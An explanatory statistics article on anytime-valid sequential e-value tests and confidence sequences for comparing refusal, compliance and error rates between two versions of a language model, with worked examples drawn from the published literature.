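# Sequential multinomial tests for comparing refusals, compliance and errors between two AI model versions

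## The comparison, and why repeated looks at the data need special tests

A sequential multinomial test is a statistical test for counts in several categories, designed for repeated use as the counts grow. Researchers have long used sequential tests in clinical trials, and technology companies now use them to compare two versions of a web page or program. They also suit a routine task in AI development, which is comparing a language model in service (version A) with a changed model that may replace it (version B). An evaluator sends prompts to both and sorts the responses into refusals, compliance and errors to find out whether the versions differ.

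Responses arrive one after another, and generating and labeling each one costs money. Fifty prompts should be enough to notice that version B has begun to refuse half of all requests, but five thousand may be too few to detect a rise in its refusal rate from 10% to 11%. The evaluator doesn't know beforehand how large the change is. Lindon and Malek describe the same difficulty in software releases in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (2022). A good test should catch large effects early and small effects eventually. A test that works only once cannot do both, because it misses small effects if run early and leaves users exposed to large ones in the meantime if run late.

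### One label for every response

A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) assigns each response to one category. If the prompt is "How do I open a filing cabinet after losing the key?", a response that declines ("I can't help with getting past locks") is a refusal, and one that explains how to work the lock open is compliance. An error is a response with no usable refusal or answer, such as an empty output, a time-out message or a sentence that breaks off after six words.

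Many real responses fall between these categories, so the judge needs to check them in a fixed order. If there is no readable response to the prompt, the label is error. If there is a readable response but it withholds what the user asked for, the label is refusal. Every other response is labeled compliance. Under this rule, a stern warning followed by full instructions counts as compliance, and a friendly suggestion to call a locksmith, with no instructions, counts as a refusal. Wrong instructions also count as compliance, since the model attempted the task. Another evaluator might label wrong answers as errors, which would not change the mathematics as long as the rule stays the same for both versions and for the whole run.

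### The multinomial model

The usual starting point is the multinomial model. Each version has three probabilities, one per category, which sum to 1: say 0.15 for refusal, 0.80 for compliance and 0.05 for error. Each response is then like one roll of a loaded three-sided die. If θ_R, θ_C and θ_E stand for the three probabilities, any particular sequence of labels with n_R refusals, n_C compliant responses and n_E errors has probability

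θ_R^(n_R) × θ_C^(n_C) × θ_E^(n_E).

The order of the labels does not enter the formula. Under this model the evaluator can throw away everything except the three counts.

The multinomial model assumes that responses are independent, meaning that earlier labels don't help predict the next one if the probabilities are already known, and that those probabilities stay fixed for the whole run. The prompts don't have to be alike. A request for a soup recipe hardly ever draws a refusal and a request for working malware usually does, but if the evaluator draws every prompt at random from one large pool, the next response always has the same overall chance of being a refusal, which is the average over the pool. The assumptions can fail if the harmful prompts all come in the first hour, ten rewordings of one request arrive in a row, or somebody updates the AI model halfway through.

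### Three ways to collect the responses

In a deployed system, the developer can assign users at random to version A or version B. In a cautious form of this, called a canary test, a small share of users gets the new version while engineers watch for errors. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, so a lasting difference in refusals is evidence that the versions behave differently. However, the evaluator does not control the prompts, and one user may send forty on the same subject.

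Away from live users, the evaluator can draw two separate samples from a pool of prompts and give one to each version. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2022) study the general form of this arrangement in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*. They assume two streams of independent observations and test whether both come from the same source. The data arrive in blocks. Before each block begins, the analyst fixes the number of observations from each stream, which can differ from block to block.

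The third design gives every prompt to both versions. Lindon and Malek retell an example from Abraham Wald, one of the founders of sequential analysis, that shows its advantage. Two guns fire at a target at the same moment, many times over, in gusty weather. The wind changes the chance of a hit from one shot to the next, but it affects both guns equally, so the comparison stays fair. Prompts act like the wind, since a sensitive request raises the chance of refusal for both versions. However, A's and B's responses to a shared prompt are no longer independent. Merely alternating between the versions does not create this dependence. Turner and colleagues treat the order A, B, A, B as a special case of their two streams, with a fresh independent draw at every step.

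### How an ordinary test goes wrong

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that both versions have the same probabilities of refusal, compliance and error. A false positive, or Type I error, is a rejection of the null hypothesis when it is true. The standard test for a table of counts is the chi-squared test. It squares the difference between each observed count and the count expected under the null hypothesis, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

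Suppose that after 200 separate prompts each, version A has 30 refusals, 160 compliant responses and 10 errors, and version B has 44, 148 and 8. If the versions were the same, the best estimate of each version's counts would be 37, 154 and 9. The gaps of 7, 6 and 1 give a total of about 3.3. With two versions and three categories, the total exceeds 5.99 by chance alone in about 5% of evaluations, so 3.3 is unremarkable. The p-value, which is the probability of a total at least this large under the null hypothesis, is 0.19.

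That 5% belongs to one test on a sample whose size the evaluator fixed in advance. An evaluator who sees 0.19, runs another hundred prompts and tests again has given chance a second opportunity. Successive looks share most of their data, so the opportunities overlap, and the error rate climbs more slowly than it would for unrelated tests (ten unrelated tests at 5% produce at least one false positive 40% of the time). But it does climb. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe measured the effect in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), with exact calculations for yes-or-no data and further results for normal and exponential observations. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Sequential Testing of Multinomial Hypotheses with Applications to Detecting Implementation Errors*, quote the figure for chi-squared tests: as few as five looks can raise a 5% error rate to 14%. Pocock (1978), in *Size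 of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, prints the same number and carries the series further, for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data:

| Looks at the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

Pocock adds that other types of data behave much the same way. A recent simulation gave a very similar result. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated two-group studies with no real effect and looked at the data 100 times in each, and 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive.

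The 100% in the last column follows from a theorem of probability, the law of the iterated logarithm. Under the null hypothesis, the standardised difference between the groups keeps fluctuating as data accumulate, and given enough time it crosses any fixed threshold. Since the 1950s, statisticians have called the practice of collecting data until this happens "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Researchers can do this without bad faith. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists in an anonymous survey admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

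Real counts fluctuate in the same way. Pocock took the tumour responses from a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and calculated what the chi-squared statistic would have been at each of five looks. The values were 1.63, 0.92, 0.04, 3.25 and 4.25. The 5% threshold for two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome is 3.84, so someone who saw only the last table would have announced a difference between the drug combinations, even though there was almost none two looks earlier.

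Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation in the chi-squared test, but it also loses its error guarantee when the analyst stops collecting data because the result looks good. Turner and colleagues confirmed this by simulation.

The most direct comparison for multinomial counts is a simulation in the appendix to the 2022 version of Lindon and Malek's work. They generated data under a true null hypothesis and monitored each run with both the chi-squared test at 5% and their own anytime-valid test, which keeps its error guarantee however often the analyst looks and whenever the analyst stops. In 10,000 simulations, they report 654 false rejections by the chi-squared test and 37 by the anytime-valid test. The chi-squared test made more errors, as expected, but its rate of only 6.5% is lower than Pocock's figure for two looks, and the 2020 version of the same work puts the error rate of a continuously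 monitored chi-squared test above 44%. If the true number of simulations was 1,000, the rates would be 65% and 3.7%, which both fit the theory. A misprint in the total seems the most likely explanation.

Clinical trials have long used a compromise, the group-sequential design, in which the analysts fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each one. In Pocock's table, the threshold for five looks is a p-value of 0.0158, which the lymphoma trial would not have met. The guarantee covers only the planned looks, so an evaluator whose result is still inconclusive at the last one cannot run more prompts and keep the guarantee.

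### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

Anytime-valid tests replace the p-value with a different measure of evidence, which is easiest to explain as a bet. Suppose the evaluator knows from a very long record that version A refuses with probability 0.2, complies with probability 0.7 and makes an error with probability 0.1. The null hypothesis is that version B has the same probabilities. A bettor who doubts this starts with 1 unit of money and, before each of B's responses, divides all the money they have among the three categories. The odds are fair under the null hypothesis, so a winning stake pays 5 times its amount on refusal, 1/0.7 times on compliance and 10 times on error.

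Say the bettor suspects extra refusals and puts 30% on refusal, 60% on compliance and 10% on error. A refusal then multiplies the bettor's money by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, compliance multiplies it by 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and an error leaves it unchanged. If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If version B does refuse 30% of prompts and comply with 60%, the money typically grows by about 3% per response and reaches 20 units after roughly a hundred responses.

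A bettor who starts with 1 unit in a fair game, and can never hold less than zero, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game goes on. To see why, picture 1,000 such bettors who each stop on reaching 20. Because the game is fair, they hold 1,000 units between them on average at any later moment. Every winner holds at least 20 and nobody holds less than zero, so on average there can be no more than 50 winners. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a general error rate α the target is 1/α, so an evaluator who will tolerate only 1% false positives must wait for 100 units.

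The formal terms translate this story. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, such as the bettor's money after a fixed number of rounds. An e-process is a running e-value, updated with each observation, which still has expected value at most 1 at whatever moment the analyst stops. The reason for stopping may be a striking result, an empty budget or a manager's impatience, so long as the decision uses no knowledge of responses still to come. In symbols, if E_t is the e-process after t responses and the null hypothesis holds, then

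P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

The words "for some t" mean that the inequality covers every look at the data, a guarantee that an ordinary p-value lacks. The rejection therefore stands even if later bets lose and the e-process falls after passing 20.

The bettor must place each bet before the response comes in, and should put some money on every category. The second rule matters when errors are rare, because a bettor who puts nothing on errors loses everything at the first one and can't win it back, whatever the later responses show. Good bets also require some idea of how the versions differ. The multinomial e-process of Lindon and Malek bases its bets on the responses so far.

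In practice nobody knows A's probabilities exactly, so the null hypothesis says only that A and B share the same three probabilities, and there are infinitely many candidates for their values. Ramdas and colleagues handle this with a separate betting game against each candidate, all played on the same responses. The e-process is the amount of money the poorest bettor has. When even that bettor has reached 20 units, every candidate looks implausible. The games are fair only if the model behind the odds is right. That model treats responses as independent draws, which they may not be when prompts are reused.

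The 5% is also an upper limit, and the true false positive rate is often lower. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, the e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies. Part of the gap arises because the guarantee also covers later looks that the researcher did not take, which could have produced more false positives. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how an evaluator who commits to a maximum sample size can close some of this gap by lowering the threshold below 1/α. The evaluator can still stop early, but continuing past the maximum may void the guarantee. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, defend the gap because accepting it gives evaluators a useful freedom. An evaluator who stops at an e-value of 12 has not reached the threshold of 20, but can resume next month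 and multiply the old e-value by the one from the new data.

An evaluator who finds a difference usually also wants to know its size. A confidence sequence gives a range after each response, and all of these ranges contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. To build one, the analyst runs a separate betting game against every possible value of, say, B's refusal rate, and at each moment keeps the values against which the bettor holds less than 20 units. The 95% probability for an ordinary confidence interval applies only at a single sample size. If an evaluator computed such an interval after every response and kept only the values inside all of them, no values would remain, given enough data.

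## Confidence sequences for one version's category probabilities

The simplest use of these tests involves only one version. Suppose the evaluator knows from a long record that version A refuses 20% of the prompts in some pool, complies with 75% and makes errors on 5%, and wants to check that these rates still hold after the developer moves the model to new hardware. The null hypothesis is a single set of probabilities, θ0 = (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). Someone betting against this hypothesis would normally need to guess the new probabilities. Lindon and Malek's test spreads the bettor's starting money over every possible guess, so the bettor doesn't have to choose one.

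### Building the e-process

Suppose there is one bettor for each possible set of probabilities θ = (θ_R, θ_C, θ_E), who always divides their money among the three categories in proportions θ. Let S = (S_R, S_C, S_E) be the counts after n responses, and write θ^S for θ_R^(S_R) × θ_C^(S_C) × θ_E^(S_E). If the odds are fair under θ0, the bettor with proportions θ has multiplied their initial stake by θ^S / θ0^S after those n responses. The evaluator divides 1 unit of money among all the bettors at the start and tracks their total.

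A Dirichlet distribution describes how the evaluator shares out the money. It has one positive number per category, α = (α_R, α_C, α_E), and gives the bettor with proportions θ a share proportional to θ_R^(α_R − 1) × θ_C^(α_C − 1) × θ_E^(α_E − 1). With α = (1, 1, 1) every bettor gets the same share, which is the uniform prior. Larger numbers concentrate the money around the proportions of α itself. Adding up the crowd's winnings gives

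O_n(θ0) = [Beta(α + S) / Beta(α)] / θ0^S,

where Beta(v) = Γ(v_R) Γ(v_C) Γ(v_E) / Γ(v_R + v_C + v_E), and Γ(k) is (k − 1)! for whole numbers. For the uniform prior this is just 2 × S_R! × S_C! × S_E! / (n + 2)!, divided by θ0^S.

O_n is a Bayes factor, which a Bayesian statistician would read as the odds that the null hypothesis is false, given even prior odds. Lindon and Malek use it only as a test statistic. Its error guarantee holds for any α that the evaluator chooses before seeing the data.

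The evaluator can also update the total one response at a time. Before response n, the crowd's combined bet on category i is

b_i = (α_i + S_i) / (α_R + α_C + α_E + n − 1),

with S_i counting the earlier responses in that category. If the response falls in category i, the total is multiplied by b_i / θ0,i. Under the uniform prior the first bet is 1/3 on each category, so a refusal would take the total from 1 to (1/3)/0.20 = 1.67. The next bet is then 1/2 on refusal and 1/4 on each of the others, and a compliant response would bring the total down to 1.67 × 0.25/0.75 = 0.56.

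If θ0 is true, category i comes up with probability θ0,i, so the average multiplier is the sum of θ0,i × b_i / θ0,i. The θ0,i cancel, leaving the sum of the bets, which is 1. The expected next value of O_n therefore always equals its current value, which makes O_n a martingale. By Ville's inequality, an evaluator who tolerates a false positive rate of u rejects θ0 when O_n reaches 1/u.

Lindon and Malek print the uniform-prior bet with n + d in the denominator, where d is the number of categories. The denominator should be n − 1 + d, which also agrees with their first bet of 1/d. With the printed formula, the bets add up to less than 1. Code that used it would keep the error guarantee, but after 100 responses the total would be only 3/103 of the correct value. *Anytime-Valid Multinomial Count Sequential p-Value*, a short Python function, works from the counts instead. The sequential p-value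 is the smallest value that 1/O_n has taken so far, or 1 if O_n has never exceeded 1.

The cancellation in the martingale argument requires the next response to have category probabilities θ0 regardless of earlier responses. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (Ryu and Wornell, 2024) states the condition in this form. For single labels, it is equivalent to the multinomial model's assumption of independent draws with fixed probabilities. If the prompts arrive in runs of similar requests, one refusal makes the next more likely, which violates the condition. Because the crowd bets more on refusal after every refusal, it can then make money even though the overall refusal rate is exactly 20%.

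### A worked example

Suppose the first 100 responses contain 30 refusals, 65 compliant responses and 5 errors, and the expected counts under the null hypothesis are 20, 75 and 5. An ordinary chi-squared test gives 100/20 + 100/75 + 0 = 6.33 and a p-value of about 0.042, so an evaluator who planned a single look at 100 responses would reject the null at the 5% level. The e-value under the uniform prior is about 0.22, far below the 20 needed to reject at that level. Because it is below 1, the data are less probable under the uniform mixture of alternatives than under the null.

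Part of the explanation is that 100 responses do not contain much evidence. In hindsight, the best proportions to bet were the observed ones. A bettor who had used them from the start would now hold (0.30/0.20)^30 × (0.65/0.75)^65 = 17.5 units, which is still less than the 20 needed to reject. The crowd's average cannot exceed its best member's winnings, so no choice of prior could have led to a rejection here.

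The rest of the gap arises because the evaluator does not know the best bet in advance. Most bettors backed proportions that fit the data badly, such as 60% errors, and lost nearly everything, so the average is about 81 times smaller than the best bettor's 17.5 units. The evaluator cannot avoid this by using the current leader's winnings instead, because the winnings of whoever is ahead at each point are not a martingale. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes the average over the prior as an approximation to the maximum winnings that keeps the martingale property.

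An e-value of 0.22 isn't good evidence that nothing has changed, either. It means that the observed counts are 4.7 times as probable under θ0 as under an average over all possible probabilities, most of which nobody would have believed. If the proportions stay the same as more responses come in, the picture changes quickly:

| Refusals, compliant responses, errors | One-look chi-squared p-value | E-value, uniform prior |
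|---|---|---|
| 30, 65, 5 | 0.042 | 0.22 |
| 60, 130, 10 | 0.0018 | 1.9 |
| 90, 195, 15 | 0.00008 | 22 |

In this case, being able to check the results after every response and stop whenever the evidence is good enough requires roughly 200 extra responses.

### How fast the evidence grows

The long-run growth rate depends on how far the true probabilities θ are from θ0, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

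D(θ‖θ0) = θ_R ln(θ_R/θ0,R) + θ_C ln(θ_C/θ0,C) + θ_E ln(θ_E/θ0,E).

The divergence D(θ‖θ0) is the average logarithm of the multiplier for a bettor who knows θ and bets accordingly. It is zero when θ = θ0 and positive otherwise. Lindon and Malek prove that (1/n) ln O_n converges to D(θ‖θ0), so the crowd's money eventually grows at the same rate as this bettor's. If the null hypothesis is false, O_n is therefore certain to pass 20 at some point. In the worked example, the divergence is 0.029 if the observed proportions are the true ones, so O_n would grow by about 2.9% per response in the long run.

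The learning cost also grows, but much more slowly. Ryu and Wornell give its leading term on the logarithmic scale as (K − 1)/2 × ln n, where K is the number of categories, or ln n for three categories. Off the logarithmic scale, multiplying the sample by ten makes the crowd's handicap about ten times larger but raises the best bettor's winnings to the tenth power.

For small changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. Detecting a change half as large therefore takes about four times as many responses, plus some more to offset the additional evidence lost in estimating the category probabilities.

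Lindon and Malek illustrate the test with a simulated run of an online experiment whose software should assign users to three groups with probabilities (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Because of a bug, the actual probabilities are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The test rejects the intended probabilities at the 144th user. The sequential p-value then stays below 0.05 for the rest of the run because, by definition, it can never rise.

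Planning a sample size around 144 users would be a mistake. The divergence is 0.023, so even a bettor who knew the true probabilities would typically need about 130 users to reach 20. With a uniform prior, a run in which the observed proportions match the true ones would need about 360 users. Lindon and Malek do not state which prior they used for this run. Chance alone could account for an early finish, because even a well-informed bettor's winnings fluctuate a lot over 144 users.

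### What the choice of prior changes

The prior affects how soon the test detects a change, but not the test's false positive guarantee. Lindon and Malek suggest the uniform prior as a default and say it detects large departures from θ0 sooner. For very small departures they recommend α = kθ0, which concentrates the prior around θ0, more tightly for larger k.

The effect can be large. Take a null hypothesis of (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) and compare the uniform prior with k = 900, which puts most of the money on refusal rates within a point or two of 10%. The formula for O_n gives these approximate waiting times until the total reaches 20, for runs in which the observed proportions match the true ones:

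| True probabilities | Bettor who knows them | Uniform prior | Prior with k = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.11, 0.84, 0.05) | 5,500 | 24,000 | 11,000 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 6 | 12 | 60 |

The concentrated prior needs about 13,000 fewer responses when the refusal rate has risen by one percentage point, but about 50 more when the rate has jumped to one half. If every response goes to a real user, those 50 may matter more. An evaluator who can't decide can average the e-processes from the two priors. The average is still a valid e-process, and it is always at least half of the larger one.

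However, no prior can turn weak data into strong evidence. In the worked example with 30 refusals, a concentrated prior of α = (20, 75, 5) raises the e-value from 0.22 to about 2. Ryu and Wornell's prior, with α = 1/2 for every category, gives 0.17. Information theorists favour it because it keeps the mixture's worst-case shortfall against the best fixed bettor close to the minimum.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that any sequential bound that is tighter at some sample sizes has to be looser at others. They also find that precise tuning is unnecessary. For a related method based on normal distributions, the threshold is about 3.0 standard deviations at the sample size it is tuned for, and only about 3.6 at a sample size 100 times larger. The threshold rises faster at sample sizes below the tuned one, so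 they advise tuning for a sample size at the low end of the plausible range.

### From the test to a confidence set

To estimate the probabilities, the evaluator keeps every θ against which the crowd currently holds less than 1/u:

C_n = {θ : O_n(θ) < 1/u}.

The true θ stays in all the sets C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on with probability at least 1 − u.

Ryu and Wornell make the set's shape clearer by writing it as every θ whose divergence D(θ̂‖θ) from the observed proportions θ̂ is less than (ln(1/u) + learning cost)/n. In the worked example, ln 20 is 3.00 and the learning cost is ln 81 = 4.40, so the limit is 7.40/100 = 0.074. The set shrinks around the observed proportions as n grows. Even one response narrows the set, because it rules out a probability of zero for its category.

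A region of three-part probabilities is awkward to report, so Lindon and Malek project it onto each category. The refusal interval runs from the smallest to the largest refusal rate of any θ in the set, and the intervals for compliance and errors are defined the same way. Standard optimisation software finds these limits reliably because the set is convex. There is also a shortcut for a single category, because the θ that fits best at a given refusal rate p splits the remaining probability between compliance and errors in their observed proportions. The ends of the refusal interval are therefore the two values of p at which the divergence for "refusal or not" equals 0.074.

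For the 100 responses, the intervals are 15% to 49% for refusal, 46% to 81% for compliance and 0.5% to 18% for errors. An ordinary 95% interval for the refusal rate alone, valid for a single look, would be narrower, at about 21% to 39%. The wider intervals are valid at every sample size. They are also valid simultaneously, because each contains its true rate whenever the set contains the true θ. The same is true of intervals for any other quantities the evaluator calculates from the set, such as the ratio of refusals to compliant responses, with no correction for the number of quantities.

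Projection loses information. With 90 refusals, 195 compliant responses and 15 errors, the e-value of 22 puts θ0 outside the set, but the interval for refusals still includes 20%, though only just, and the interval for compliance includes 75%. The data rule out this combination of rates without ruling out either rate separately. An evaluator testing θ0 should therefore check whether it is in the set, rather than whether each of its rates is in the corresponding interval.

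### A separate sequence for each category

The evaluator could instead ask three yes-or-no questions (was it a refusal, was it compliance, was it an error) and run a binary e-process for each. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops betting strategies for such data. To keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%, the evaluator gives each question a third of it, which raises the threshold for each e-process from 20 to 60.

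That threshold is three times as high, but a binary process estimates only one unknown probability, so the penalty for estimating it grows like half of ln n. In the worked example, this already gives a slightly narrower interval for refusals, 16% to 47%. At 300 responses, the binary e-process for refusals, again with a uniform prior, is about 310 and easily rejects a refusal rate of 20%, while the joint test has only just reached 22.

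Ryu and Wornell compared the two approaches in simulations of up to 100 observations, measuring the size of the region of probabilities that each method did not rule out. With three categories there was little difference. The joint set was clearly smaller with more categories, but the separate sequences seemed to give a smaller region in the long run. Ryu and Wornell also proved that averaging the separate e-processes, and rejecting when the average reaches 20, never gives a larger region than dividing the allowed error rate among the separate sequences. For the 100 responses, the three binary e-values are 1.9, 1.4 and 0.06, and their average is 1.1.

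The joint test does better than the binary tests when a change moves responses between two rare categories. Suppose refusals rise from 5% to 8% and errors fall from 5% to 2% because the model now declines certain prompts on which it used to time out. Evidence then grows about 1.6 times as fast in the joint test as in the better of the binary tests. With three categories, an evaluator can reasonably use separate sequences to report each rate and the joint test to detect such shifts, as long as they divide the error budget between the two methods in advance.

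### Universal inference

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) proposes a method for almost any statistical model with a likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the unknown parameters. In its basic form, the analyst splits the data in two and estimates the parameters from one part. The analyst then divides the likelihood of the other part at this estimate by its likelihood at the null value, and rejects the null value if the ratio exceeds 1/u. The ratio is an e-value because the estimate comes from separate data. The result depends on how the data are split, but averaging over many splits reduces this dependence.

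The sequential version of universal inference needs no data split, because it scores each response with an estimate based on all the earlier ones. The observed proportions don't work as this estimate, since they give zero probability to any category that has not yet appeared. The usual remedy is to add one to each count. The estimate for category i is then (1 + S_i)/(n − 1 + 3), which is the posterior predictive probability under the uniform prior. With this estimate, universal inference for a single version and a single null value is the same test as Lindon and Malek's.

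Wasserman and colleagues recommend their method mainly for irregular models, where standard theory fails. In regular models, its confidence sets can be larger than necessary. For normally distributed data in many dimensions, they calculate that the squared radius of the split-data confidence set is about four times that of the classical set. They also note that averaging over a prior gives an equally general guarantee, but that the integral is often intractable. For category counts with a Dirichlet prior, the integral has an exact formula in terms of Beta functions.

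Universal inference is more helpful when the null hypothesis allows many values, such as "the refusal rate is at most 20%". The analyst then puts the largest likelihood among those values in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which gives the smallest ratio against any of them.

### When no value is left

If, with probability 95%, all the sets C_1, C_2, … contain the true θ, then their intersection also contains it with probability 95%. An evaluator can therefore permanently discard any value that a set has excluded, and the running intersection will be at least as narrow as the latest set. Sometimes the intersection becomes empty, which means that every possible θ lies outside at least one of the sets so far.

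Suppose version A gives 100 refusals, 850 compliant responses and 50 errors in its first 1,000 responses. The interval for its refusal rate is 6.3% to 14.8%. An unannounced update then raises the refusal rate to 30%, and after 2,000 responses the totals are 400, 1,500 and 100. The interval is now 16.1% to 24.3%. The two intervals do not overlap, so no constant refusal rate is compatible with both. The second interval contains neither the old rate of 10% nor the new rate of 30%, but an evaluator who looked only at the latest interval would have no reason to suspect this.

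If the multinomial model holds, the intersection becomes empty with probability at most 5%, because it can only be empty if the true θ has dropped out. We can therefore reject the model at the 5% level when the intersection is empty. Lindon and Malek found an empty intersection in a signup experiment at Netflix and concluded that the signup rates had changed over time. Runs of similar prompts or a judge whose standards shift can also empty the intersection. A non-empty intersection doesn't show that the assumptions hold, since a small drift may take a very long time to empty it.

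*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) turns the idea into a formal alarm. A single confidence sequence reacts slowly to a late change because the old responses dilute the new ones. The paper's method therefore starts a new sequence at every response and raises the alarm when no value lies in all the sequences. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/u responses. Setting u to 0.05 guarantees an average of only 20 responses, so an evaluator who wants at least 10,000 has to set u to 0.0001. A variant makes later sequences progressively stricter, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below u but takes longer to detect late changes.

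Once the intersection is empty, the evaluator can still estimate the average rate up to the present. Howard and colleagues give a confidence sequence for this average that does not require the rate to be constant. For the 2,000 responses above, their formula gives an average refusal rate of 20%, plus or minus about 4.6 points. This interval is nearly as narrow as the multinomial one, and it correctly describes the average of the two periods. Because the average changes over time, the evaluator should not intersect intervals computed at different times.

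If counts vary too much from batch to batch, another option is to build that variation into the null hypothesis. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) does this with an e-process for independent batches, each with its own category probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

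## Comparing two versions on separate prompts

The one-version test needs a fixed set of probabilities to test against, and an evaluator with two new versions or a new pool of prompts has no long record to take them from. Using the proportions observed in a sample from version A as the null hypothesis for version B can produce a false finding that the versions differ. Suppose both versions refuse 20% of prompts, but A refuses only 17% of a sample of 200, an ordinary shortfall of about one standard error. The test then compares B with a rate of 17%. Because B's true rate is 20%, the test is certain to reject eventually, even though the two versions refuse at the same rate.

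The null hypothesis should instead leave the shared probabilities unspecified, which makes it a composite hypothesis. An e-value for a composite hypothesis must have an expected value of at most 1 under every set of probabilities the hypothesis allows. In *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families*, Hao, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) say that all the real difficulty of comparing samples comes from this requirement. Not knowing how the versions differ is a smaller problem, because the evaluator can estimate each version's rates from earlier responses, and a bad estimate only delays the result.

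Instead of tracking the poorest of infinitely many bettors, Turner and colleagues use a single bet against one well-chosen distribution.

### An e-value for one response from each version

The evaluator takes the responses in pairs, one from A and one from B, to separate prompts. Before each pair, the evaluator estimates A's category probabilities, a, and B's, b, from the earlier pairs, and calculates their average, m = (a + b)/2. If A's response then falls in category y and B's in category y′, the e-value for the pair is

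E = a(y)/m(y) × b(y′)/m(y′).

The evaluator multiplies the e-values of successive pairs and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 20.

Suppose the current estimates, in the order refusal, compliance, error, are a = (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) and b = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05). Their average is m = (0.35, 0.60, 0.05). If A complies and B refuses, the e-value is 0.65/0.60 × 0.40/0.35 = 1.24. The nine possible results are:

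| | B refuses | B complies | B makes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| A complies | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| A makes an error | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The product grows when the responses fit the estimated difference (B refusing more than A) and shrinks when they show the opposite difference. Two responses in the same category never increase it, because a(y) × b(y) is never larger than m(y) squared.

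To see why the expected value is at most 1, suppose both versions have the same probabilities θ. A's factor then has the expected value u = Σ θ_i a_i/m_i, where the sum runs over the three categories, and B's has v = Σ θ_i b_i/m_i. If the two responses are independent, the expected value of the product is u × v. The sum of u and v is easy to calculate:

u + v = Σ θ_i (a_i + b_i)/m_i = Σ θ_i × 2 = 2.

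Two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 have a product of at most 1. With θ = (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), for example, u is 0.966 and v is 1.034, and their product is 0.999. Since this bound holds for every θ, the evaluator doesn't need to know or estimate the shared probabilities. They can even change between pairs, as long as they are the same for both members of each pair. However, multiplying u by v requires the two responses to be independent, which they may not be when both versions answer the same prompt.

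The first pair has no earlier pairs to base estimates on, so one can add 1 to each count, as in the one-version test. Both versions then start with an estimate of 1/3 for each category, and the first pair has an e-value of 1 whatever happens. If A complies and B refuses in that pair, A's estimates become (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and B's become (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A second pair with the same result then has an e-value of 1.78. For yes-or-no data, Turner and colleagues recommend adding 0.18 instead of 1, which they chose by simulation.

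### In what sense the e-value is optimal

A good e-value grows quickly when the versions differ. Validity alone doesn't ensure this, since an e-value that always equals 1 is also valid. The usual measure is the expected logarithm of the e-value, called its growth rate. Turner and colleagues prove that if a and b are the true probabilities, no other e-value for the pair has a higher growth rate. They also cite a result by the statistician Leo Breiman, which implies that the same choice minimises the expected amount of data needed to reject.

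The proof of optimality requires the set of possible distributions to be convex, so that the average of any two members is also a member. Three-category distributions meet this condition because the average of two sets of probabilities is also a set of probabilities. The null hypothesis therefore allows the average m, which is the allowed distribution hardest to tell apart from the pair (a, b).

The growth rate per pair is D(a‖m) + D(b‖m), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in the one-version test. For the estimates in the table it is 0.0113, so a bettor who knew the true rates would typically need about 264 pairs, or 528 responses, to reach 20. If A's rates were known exactly, the same bettor would need only about 129 responses from B. Not knowing the baseline roughly quadruples the total number of responses because half of the observed difference could be due to chance in A's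 sample and half to chance in B's. The test therefore has to compare each version with their midpoint, which is only half as far away as the other version. An evaluator with a long, trustworthy record of A's behaviour on the same pool of prompts should use it as the baseline.

An e-value that is optimal when a and b are known may not be optimal while the evaluator is still learning them. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025), in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, note that earlier e-values for two-by-two tables were designed for purely sequential use and are not optimal by the paper's criterion, which scores the table as a whole. They construct e-values that do better by this criterion, for yes-or-no outcomes in any number of groups. An evaluator who receives one complete table and only wants the option of adding batches later might prefer these e-values.

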